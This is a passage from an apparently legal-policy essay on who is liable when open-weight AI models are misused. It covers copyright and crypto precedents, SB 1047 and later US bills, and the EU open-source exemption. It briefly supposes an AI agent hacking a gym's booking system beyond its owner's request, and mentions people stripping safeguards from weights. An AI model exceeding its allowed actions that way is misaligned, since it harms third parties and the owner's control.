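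The court thought Napster was probably liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement. Contributory infringement, as courts then understood it, meant knowingly helping someone else infringe. *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services* quotes the court's finding that Napster knew specific infringing files were available, could have blocked the users who supplied them, and did not remove the files. Vicarious infringement means profiting directly from infringement that one has the right and ability to stop. Napster went offline in July 2001 and later filed for bankruptcy.

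### Why Grokster's makers lost without Napster's control

Two other companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away programs that connected users' computers without a central index. Neither company could see what people searched for or copied. A trial court and an appeals court ruled in their favour because the companies did not learn of particular acts of copying in time to prevent them. For a while, these rulings let software makers escape liability by offering a product they could not control.

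It is less clear that they chose the design for that reason, since a network without central servers is also cheaper to run and harder to knock offline. Gnutella, the technology behind StreamCast's program, appeared in 2000, after the record companies had sued Napster but before the appeals court ruled.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the file-sharing companies' victory. Under the inducement rule in Justice David Souter's opinion, anyone who distributes a device with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever lawful uses the device has.

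The evidence of that aim was unusually strong. In draft advertisements, StreamCast asked where Napster's users would go once the courts shut that service down. Its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because lawsuits bring publicity. Both companies helped users who emailed them about playing copied films. Neither tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of people it suspected of monitoring its network. Both sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more. Souter added that neither the lack of filters nor the advertising income would have been enough without other evidence of intent.

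The Court sent the case back without itself finding the companies liable. Grokster closed that November and agreed to pay $50 million. StreamCast lost in the trial court in 2006.

File sharing continued. People who already had the programs could keep using them. Others moved to LimeWire, which a judge shut down in 2010, or to BitTorrent, which does not depend on any one company. The record companies also sued thousands of individuals. A jury ordered one student, Joel Tenenbaum, to pay $675,000 for 30 songs, and he eventually went bankrupt. Cheap legal streaming may have done more to win listeners back than any of these lawsuits.

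The appeals court in the Betamax case had suggested another remedy, under which Sony would keep selling recorders but pay the studios a continuing royalty. Congress adopted something similar in 1992 for digital audio recorders, whose makers pay a small levy that goes to musicians and record companies. A levy on AI chips or model releases could likewise compensate people who can't prove which copy of a model harmed them. It would do little to deter careless releases, though, because the levy would be the same however careful the developer was.

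### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

The music companies next sued internet providers. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* on March 25, 2026. Cox, which had about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices over roughly two years linking its subscribers' connections to infringement. In that time it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

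All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew that customers were infringing and did too little about it.

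Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads *Cox* as apparently rejecting the older test, under which knowledge of infringement and a material contribution to it were enough for liability. Napster lost partly under that test. A similar service could still lose today, because *Cox* did not change vicarious liability. The appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox, reasoning that the company's flat monthly fee gave it no direct profit from infringement.

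Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new limit. She pointed out that a provider could now safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that another provider cut him off for piracy. She would have let copyright owners sue for aiding and abetting, but thought Cox lacked the necessary intent, partly because it knew which connection had been used but not who had used it.

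The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that *Cox* will make it harder to sue AI companies when their users infringe copyright. Closed developers probably gain more from this than releasers do, since they can see what customers are doing and receive complaints about it. *Cox* therefore weakens the incentive to give up control to avoid copyright liability, but doesn't remove it. A closed developer that charges per request may profit from an infringing request more directly than Cox did from its subscribers' infringement, so it could still face a vicarious liability claim.

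### Tornado Cash

Most cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger, so anyone can follow stolen money from one account to the next. Tornado Cash is software that prevents this tracing. A user pays a fixed amount into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, from a new account, he proves mathematically that he holds a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to, and withdraws the same amount. Observers can see the deposits and withdrawals but can't match them.

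Each pool is a smart contract, a program that runs on the computers of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main pools. Since then nobody, including the developers, has been able to change them or switch them off.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use, and said that North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law let the government block foreigners' "property", and the judges reasoned that a program nobody can own, or keep others from using, is not property. They also observed that the software still worked despite the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

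That ruling depended on the meaning of one word in a 1977 statute and did not decide whether the developers were responsible for what criminals did. Prosecutors had meanwhile charged one of them, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They focused on what he and his colleagues still controlled, especially the website through which most people reached the pools. They also argued that the developers knew hackers were using the service and made money from tokens tied to its success. Storm's lawyers replied that he had no power to stop the hackers.

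On August 6, 2025, the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison. It deadlocked on the other two charges, so prosecutors could try him on those again. Two weeks later, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. In September, Storm asked the judge to throw out the conviction.

A Dutch court had been harsher in May 2024, when it sentenced another of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering. The judges found that he was not excused by the fact that the software ran by itself, because he and his colleagues had designed it that way and could have built in a means of stopping abuse.

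Someone who runs a mixing service and personally handles the money has a much weaker defence. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixing service Bitcoin Fog, as reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

### *Risley v. Uniswap*

In the case most like the hospital patients' claim, investors bought worthless tokens on Uniswap, a set of smart contracts that lets anyone create and trade cryptocurrency tokens. The investors could not find out who had issued the tokens, so they sued Uniswap Labs, which developed the software, and its chief executive, Hayden Adams.

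Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who also presided over Storm's trial, dismissed the investors' case against Uniswap in August 2023. CryptoSlate quotes her as saying that the investors wanted "a scapegoat" because the people they sought were "unidentifiable". She compared the claim to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. Uniswap's code had worked as intended, and the fraud was in the tokens that other people had written.

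An appeals court agreed in February 2025 that the federal securities claims should fail, but it sent the state-law claims back to Failla. The investors' remaining claims were that Uniswap had aided and abetted fraud, broken consumer protection laws and enriched itself unjustly, and she dismissed them for good on March 2, 2026. According to the law firm Croke Fairchild (2026), she reasoned that a neutral marketplace does not give "substantial assistance" to fraud, even if scams are common on it. The complaint also failed to connect Uniswap's actions to the investors' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uniswap Labs Crypto Exchange Spared From ‘Scam Token’ Lawsuit* (2026).

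Aiding and abetting fraud is a tort, so *Risley* is closer than the other cases to a suit over an AI model. But the investors lost only money and were not suing for ordinary negligence.

### Applying the cases to a releaser

| Defendant | Control over misuse | Knowledge of misuse | Encouragement | Profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | None after sale | General | None | From each recorder | Won |
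| Napster | Ran the index and could block users | Specific files | Not needed | Expected it from a growing audience | Lost |
| Grokster and StreamCast | None over copying | Most use was unlawful | Strong evidence | Advertising | Grokster settled, StreamCast lost |
| Cox | Could disconnect subscribers | Specific connections | None | Flat fee | Won on contributory infringement |
| Storm | The website, but not the pools | Hackers used the service | Disputed | Tokens | Convicted on one charge of three |
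| Uniswap Labs | Its website, but not other people's tokens | Scams were common | None proved | Claim of unjust profit failed | Won |

Lacking control after publication would help a releaser under most of these decisions. If the gang that attacked the hospital had used a closed model, the patients could argue that the developer should have suspended its account, much as Napster could have blocked a user. They couldn't make that argument about downloaded weights. But a releaser may keep some control, as Storm did over his website. A company that publishes weights and also sells access to the same model on its own servers would be responsible for how it runs that service. The Dutch judges would also blame the releaser for choosing a form of distribution it could not stop, which is close to how negligence law treats the decision to publish.

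Nearly everyone who releases a model knows that some people will misuse it. Under *Sony* and *Cox*, and the aiding and abetting cases on which Failla relied, such general knowledge isn't enough for liability. Sotomayor gives the example of someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. A company that offers weights to millions of strangers may be just as certain that one of them will commit a crime, but it doesn't know which one.

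The analogy with tort law is weakest here, because negligence does not require intent. In *Grokster*, the failure to filter mattered only as evidence of what the companies wanted users to do, whereas the patients could sue over the careless omission itself. A developer that released a model without safety testing could therefore avoid liability in a case like *Cox* but still be liable to the patients.

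Profit alone decided none of these cases. Sony made money on every Betamax, including those that people used illegally. Souter gave weight to Grokster's advertising income because most of the use that produced it was unlawful. A chip maker that releases a model to sell more hardware also earns more as use grows, but if nearly all of that use is lawful, its income is weak evidence of its intentions. Income would be stronger evidence against a website that charges for a model stripped of its safeguards and draws most of its customers from hacking forums.

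The greatest danger for a releaser that advertises its model as unrestricted is being found to have encouraged misuse. The word "unrestricted" alone probably proves little, because novelists and security researchers also dislike refusals. By contrast, StreamCast's program Morpheus let people search for "Top 40" songs, which were certain to be copyrighted. The case against the releaser would be stronger if its advertisements promised working ransomware, or if it courted criminals whom a closed service had just banned. Its private messages and support forum replies could matter as much as its slogans. If its staff helped a user who asked how to make the model lock a hospital's computers, that exchange would give patients suing the company much of their evidence.

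In *Grokster*, the copyright owners did not have to show that any particular user had seen an advertisement. The patients would still have to link the model to the attack, and their case would be stronger if the gang had chosen the model because of how the company promoted it.

Large releasers can avoid most of this risk. Cox's contract prohibited infringement, and the Court counted Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it did not encourage copying. Amazon's ban on removing Ergo's safeguards could serve the same purpose, even though people ignored it. Inducement liability is more likely to fall on people who market copies with the safeguards removed, many of whom could not be made to pay damages.

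## American bills on AI developers' liability, from SB 1047 to the CLAIM Act

Legislators can decide who is liable when someone misuses a modified copy of an open-weight model, while judges have to apply rules made for guns, video recorders and factory machines. California came close to settling the question in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against catastrophes, including ones that criminals caused with modified copies. The bill never became law, but California and New York later passed milder laws, and members of Congress have since proposed several different approaches.

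### The models and copies SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the calculation threshold, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation. The bill did not exempt open models, but many cost too little to train to be covered. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its open model V3, released three months after the bill failed, cost about $5.6 million.

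The bill also made the developer of a covered model responsible for its derivatives. These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed without further training, for example by editing the weights to remove refusals. Someone who modified a model took over responsibility only by fine-tuning it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations costing more than $10 million, which made them the developer of a new covered model. Anyone who spent less, such as a hobbyist who removed a model's safeguards on a $400 laptop, would have had no duties under the bill, and the company that published the original would have had to anticipate such changes.

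SB 1047's wording on fine-tuned copies appears to contain a drafting mistake. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excludes nearly all such copies. Calvin, who worked for a group that sponsored the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the figure was meant to free small modifiers from any obligation. The original model's developer could have argued for the literal reading in court, but it would probably not have helped much, because the bill also covered harm that the release of the original model had "materially enabled".

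### What a developer had to do

Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The tests had to account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. If the model or a derivative still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release it.

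The bill counted mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as critical harm. It also counted mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did the same. Other harms of similar gravity qualified. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

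The attack on the hospital in the earlier example, with two injured patients and a $5 million claim, falls far short of that. The state could still have sought penalties if releasing the model had created an unreasonable risk of something much worse, because the bill allowed them for any violation that injured someone. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing power, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. The patients could not have sued under the bill, but they would have kept their ordinary tort claims.

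Two further provisions dealt with companies' attempts to avoid liability. The bill would have voided contract terms that waived liability under it, or shifted that liability to users in return for access, so an indemnity like the one in NVIDIA's licence would not have covered a violation. Courts could also have made a parent company pay if it had set up its subsidiaries to avoid liability unreasonably.

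### The fight over open models

Open-model developers objected mainly to being held liable for changes other people made to their models. Meta wrote to Wiener that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla (2024) published a joint letter with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI. The letter compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will type a ransom note with it. The comparison was weak, since a ransom note is far less serious than a critical harm. The letter also objected, more practically, that a developer could hardly name in advance the tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about every derivative.

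Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, predicted in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that developers would stop releasing open models in response to SB 1047. She noted that small companies had advanced models only because large ones had published them. As evidence that rules discourage releases, she cited Meta's decision to withhold a new model from Europe. That decision shows that companies react to regulation, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to liability for misuse. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* made the same prediction and quoted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who said the bill would "shackle" open-source development.

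Lofgren also feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would make it risky to build a business on someone else's model. Wiener had already answered part of this concern in Transformer's *Wiener*, where he explained that the duty to shut a model down covered only models in the developer's possession. The bill's final text is explicit about this, so a developer that released its weights would not have had to recall copies from other people's computers. Wiener also said that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model, but the threshold was $10 million, so this was true only of very expensive fine-tuning.

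The August amendments met some of the other objections. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the test from negligence law, and no longer required developers to specify their tests before training began. They allowed penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be liable for the acts of a criminal who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. It is less clear what would have happened if the criminal could have downloaded a rival's model instead. A court might have decided that the model he used had "materially enabled" the attack, which would have been easier for victims to prove than the usual but-for causation.

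Mozilla still opposed the bill after it passed, and one of the remaining provisions favoured closed developers. In deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of companies with equally powerful models. The comparison would not have been conclusive, but most of those companies' models were closed, so it would have partly supported AI Frontiers' complaint about closed developers' customs.

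The State Senate gave the bill its final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a law based on size would give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. V3 succeeded soon afterwards at a small fraction of the $100 million threshold, which supports his point about size. Newsom did not mention open models, so the veto is no evidence that lawmakers accepted the open developers' case.

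### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

Newsom appointed an expert group after the veto, and in September 2025 he signed Senator Scott Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Wiener's office presented it as a way to write companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but drops the minimum cost. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller developers have lighter duties. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists late amendments that softened the bill further, including one that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation.

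SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on risky releases, no damages for victims and no rule making developers responsible for derivatives. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so a large developer that releases weights has the same paperwork as a closed one. If a developer promises in its framework to test copies with the safeguards removed and doesn't, the state can fine it. The hospital patients could also use the broken promise as evidence in a negligence suit. A company can reduce both risks by promising less in its framework.

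New York's RAISE Act started closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If someone else misused a model, the developer was responsible only if its own conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable result of that conduct, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. That is close to what the patients would have to prove in a negligence case anyway.

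Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to model it more closely on California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky deployment and cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it gives a company almost no financial reason to prefer either open-weight or closed release.

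Congress may override both laws and a similar Illinois law. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that two federal proposals would do so: the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, and a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. A revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place. The state laws do not provide compensation to victims, so overriding them would not change who bears the cost of an accident.

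Anthropic's draft could matter more for open weights because it would also stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. To block a dangerous model, the federal government would have to persuade a federal court, which would give the government's experts no deference. An order issued after the weights were public would have almost no effect.

### Strict liability in the states

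Several states have considered changing liability law itself. Besides the proposals in California and New York, AI Frontiers lists others in Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Vermont.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. This liability would apply only if the model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it, and if no user or modifier intended the harm or could have foreseen it. The bill did not become law in 2025.

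The bill would not cover either of the invented lawsuits, because the teenager was using the model himself and the gang meant to attack the hospital. It would cover a case in which an agent hacks a gym's booking system when the agent's owner only wanted a place in a class. If that agent ran on open weights, the releaser would be liable on the same terms as a closed developer. The releaser would not be liable if the person who modified the model should have foreseen the problem, and the gym would then have to collect damages from that person.

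The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has proposed a stricter model bill for state legislatures. It treats a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its AI model unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters it". A developer that releases open weights could rarely use that exception, because it is well known in the industry that people remove safeguards. Victims could sue developers, distributors and deployers together.

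The model bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto another business. The institute wants this rule to protect small companies from one-sided terms, but the rule would also weaken the separate contracts that Amazon and Moonshot require from large firms selling access to their open models. A company that releases a model could no longer use such contracts to pass on its own share of the cost.

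### Federal proposals

The Trump administration has been inconsistent on developers' liability. A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum recommends that developers not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those arguing that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Both positions favour fewer new regulations, but the first would shield the developer from claims by the hospital patients, while the second would leave those claims to existing law.

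| Proposal | Who would be affected | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and deployers of any AI system | A federal right to sue for carelessness, defects and broken warranties | Introduced in September 2025 |
| RISE Act | Developers of AI that licensed professionals use | Protection from some lawsuits, on conditions | Introduced in June 2025 |
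| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Civil and criminal liability for hacking | Introduced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers whose agents harm others | Easier lawsuits for third parties | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

None of these is law, and any bill Congress has not passed will lapse when its current term ends in January 2027. Another discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

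### How the AI LEAD Act would treat public weights

Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote the *AI LEAD Act*, the most detailed of these proposals. It has no size threshold and no exemption for open source. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, for their own use or someone else's. That covers Meta and Moonshot, and probably also a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model, because the bill counts fine-tuning as design.

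A victim could sue a developer for careless design, for inadequate warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or, under strict liability, for a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Drug & Device Law Blog (2025), written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This omission matters little for weights, since every faithful copy is identical. The blog also objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable.

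The bill would impose strict liability for a defect present at the time of "sale or distribution", so the teenager's parents would apparently not have to show that a free release was commercial. The bill also covers misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee, so the patients would have a better claim than under New York's *Robinson* decision, in which a manufacturer was not liable because a factory had altered its machine.

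The developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification, meaning a change the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. An Apache or MIT licence authorises almost any change. A licence like Amazon's forbids the removal of safeguards, but Amazon could hardly claim it didn't expect people to try. So the exception would seldom help a developer if a hobbyist removed the safeguards from its open-weight model.

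To claim careless design, the patients would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a model trained without hacking data, would have reduced the risk. Their argument for a staged release fits the bill poorly, because the bill's definition of design covers data, training and testing but not how the developer publishes the model. They could make that argument under state law, which the bill mostly preserves. They would also still have to prove which model the gang used.

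Users of open models would gain a good deal from the bill. It would make terms that waive a victim's rights or unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, which would remove the main obstacle to the injured pool owner's $40,000 claim. It also counts financial injury as harm, which would help him claim the $60,000 in lost takings and might help the café next door. Both would still have to show a close enough link between the releaser's fault and their loss.

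Under the bill, the deployer is liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. An American shop that used Kimi K3 in its customer-support chat could have to pay for Moonshot's mistakes and then seek repayment from the company in Beijing. A firm that deployed a copy from an anonymous modifier would be in a similar position. The rule partly solves the judgment-proof problem, since there is often a solvent business somewhere in the chain, but it doesn't help when a gang runs the model itself.

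Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States before making a model available there. An agent makes it easier to serve a lawsuit but does not guarantee that anyone will pay the judgment. The attorney general could ask a court to bar a company that refused, though copies already on American computers would remain. Together, these rules would probably push cautious businesses towards developers with American assets, whether their models are open or closed.

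The bill would also apply to lawsuits over harm and conduct that predate it. This would be hardest on open-weight developers, who might face claims over models they released years earlier and can no longer fix or withdraw.

### Agents, intended crimes and accidents

The newer proposals focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing to websites or running programs. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. The news release carried by Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a way to clarify when developers are liable for harm that "their agents" cause to others.

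The developer of a closed model often supplies the agent too, but with open weights, a stranger may add the tools and instructions that turn the model into an agent, and run it on a rented computer. A law that counts this as the original developer's agent could make the developer liable for what strangers build. If the law covers only agents that the developer itself supplies, the developer could avoid liability by releasing the weights and leaving others to build the agents.

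A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers liable for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley had argued for the idea at a hearing the day before, which put him at odds with much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A closed company that runs its own agent is both developer and operator, while a company that only publishes weights is at most the developer. The operator of an open agent may be a hobbyist, whom the threat of prosecution would deter more than the threat of damages. The bill would deter those who release weights only if the developer remains liable for its share when a stranger runs the agent.

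The SAFE AI Act discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Like the Rhode Island bill, it seems aimed at accidents. Liability for open-weight models is easier to apply to accidents, because a business whose agent has gone wrong usually knows which model it was running and has no strong reason to hide it. The gang that attacked the hospital intended the harm and would hide everything it could. A rule for unintended actions could therefore treat open and closed developers fairly equally, but it would not cover intentional harm, for which the two differ most.

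### A safe harbour for professional use

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from lawsuits when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, relies on their AI to serve a client. NBC News reports that the professional would remain responsible for the advice, and that a developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails.

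A releaser could meet that condition about as easily as a closed developer, since nearly all popular open models already come with a model card, though many cards would need more detail about failures. The Act would not affect the teenager or the hospital patients, because no professional used the model to serve them. It would affect a patient whose doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis from an open model running on the clinic's own computers. The doctor, who is usually insured, would pay instead of the releaser.

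### Which bills would narrow the gap

In the earlier example, a company could earn 100 from a closed service that caused expected harm of 60, or R from publishing a model that caused expected harm of 90. It paid for half of the harm from the closed service and 5% of the harm from the published model.

Suppose the LEAD Act raised those shares to 60% for the closed developer and 20% for the releaser, because victims would have stronger claims against both but would still find it harder to prove a case over downloaded weights. A law on agents that covered only closed services might raise the closed developer's share to 80% and leave the releaser's at 5%. Suppose also that a third of all the harm came from professional use, and that the RISE Act therefore removed that third from what each developer owed. All these figures are invented.

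| Rule | Closed service keeps | Releaser pays | Company opens if R exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70 | 4.5 | 74.5 |
| LEAD Act | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| Agent law that misses releasers | 52 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| RISE Act | 80 | 3 | 83 |

The LEAD Act and the RISE Act both bring the threshold closer to 100, its level without any liability, so both weaken the incentive to publish to avoid damages. Victims of the closed service would collect 36 under the LEAD Act but only 20 under the RISE Act. They would collect the most, 48, under the agent law, as long as the company kept the service closed. But a company with an R of 60 would now publish its weights, and victims would collect 4.5.

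The CLAIM Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill might or might not let developers avoid liability by releasing weights, depending on how they treat a developer whose model someone else has turned into an agent. The simplest safeguard would be a sentence stating that publishing weights does not end a developer's responsibility for foreseeable uses of the model. Open developers would object, as they did to SB 1047, and their objection would have some merit if the law judged them by precautions that only a closed developer can take.

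SB 1047 would have treated the most dangerous models differently, by banning releases that posed an unreasonable risk. In the worked example, damages did little to stop the company from publishing a model five times as harmful. The ban's effect would not have depended on R, provided someone enforced it before the upload. The SAFE AI Act would combine liability with a federal power to block dangerous models, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

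## The European Union's exemption for open-source software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use online. It imposes no-fault (strict) liability on manufacturers of defective products, but exempts free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". The exemption probably covers few of the open-weight models that large companies release, because most of those companies have a commercial reason for releasing them. If it covered every open-weight model, a company could avoid no-fault liability in Europe by publishing its weights.

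### When and where the new rules apply

The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from December 9. Earlier products stay under the previous directive, from 1985. These should include models such as Kimi K3 and Ergo, but it is less clear which directive applies when someone downloads one of them in 2027. Under European guidance, the rules for a physical product depend on when that individual item went on sale, so a new kettle can fall under the new directive even if its design is old. Courts have yet to decide whether the same is true of downloads.

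A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by December 9. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, bringing the total to at least four, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

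In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for losses caused by the delay.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, though an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Januschewsky notes that victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify on their own.

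If the swimming pool accident happened in Europe, the swimmer's $200,000 claim and the owner's $40,000 claim for his injuries would both be for a kind of harm the directive covers. The owner could also recover income he lost because he was hurt. But he lost the $60,000 in takings because the city closed the pool, so that claim would probably fail, as would the café's. The licence would not affect the injury claims, because no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the directive.

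Someone who loses her savings to a scammer gets nothing under these rules, whether the scammer used an open model or a closed one.

### Four releasers

The details of the exemption are mostly in the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. Courts use recitals to interpret an article but can't use them to override it.

The exemption applies most clearly to a university that trains a medical model with public money and posts it on Hugging Face under the Apache licence. The recitals presume that non-profit organisations supply open-source software outside commercial activity, and that posting it on an open repository does not place it on the market. The university would lose the exemption if it charged hospitals for the model. Even with the exemption, a patient could sue the university for negligence under national law, so it has much less protection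 than American gun makers have.

A cloud company might give its model away and earn money by renting out the computers that run it. The directive does not mention this arrangement, though it treats free supply as commercial in some cases, such as a product handed out in a sponsoring campaign. The Cyber Resilience Act, a software security law that the EU adopted on the same day, goes further by listing ways of making money from free software, including providing a platform to sell other services. A court could apply that list to the directive, or decide that legislators left it out on purpose. The company could also argue that the exemption covers software "developed or supplied" non-commercially, so a free upload is enough even if the development was commercial. That argument is weak because the company uploads the model to attract paying customers.

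The recitals treat software supplied in exchange for personal data as a commercial supply, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that makes people register and accept marketing emails before they download its model is therefore supplying it commercially. It is less clear how the recitals apply to a company that records names in order to trace misuse. Tracing misuse doesn't obviously make the software itself more secure, so the company might lose the exemption by trying to find out who has its model.

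**A Chinese laboratory** has no European office and publishes its weights under the MIT licence. If it also sells API access to the model, it is in much the same position as the cloud company. The directive applies to foreign manufacturers too, but a victim who wins in a German court may struggle to collect damages in China.

For that reason, the directive lets victims claim from certain businesses in Europe when the manufacturer is abroad. They can claim from the importer, which places the foreign product on the European market, or from the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that the manufacturer has appointed in writing for specified tasks. If there is neither, they can claim from a company that stores, packs or ships the product. These rules suit physical goods better than downloads, because when Europeans download a model directly from the laboratory's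 own page, there may be no separate importer, and nobody packs or ships anything.

The developer's representative in Europe is a more promising target for a claim. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one. It exempts developers of open-source models unless the models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A victim of one of the most powerful Chinese open models could therefore probably claim from the representative, if the laboratory has appointed one.

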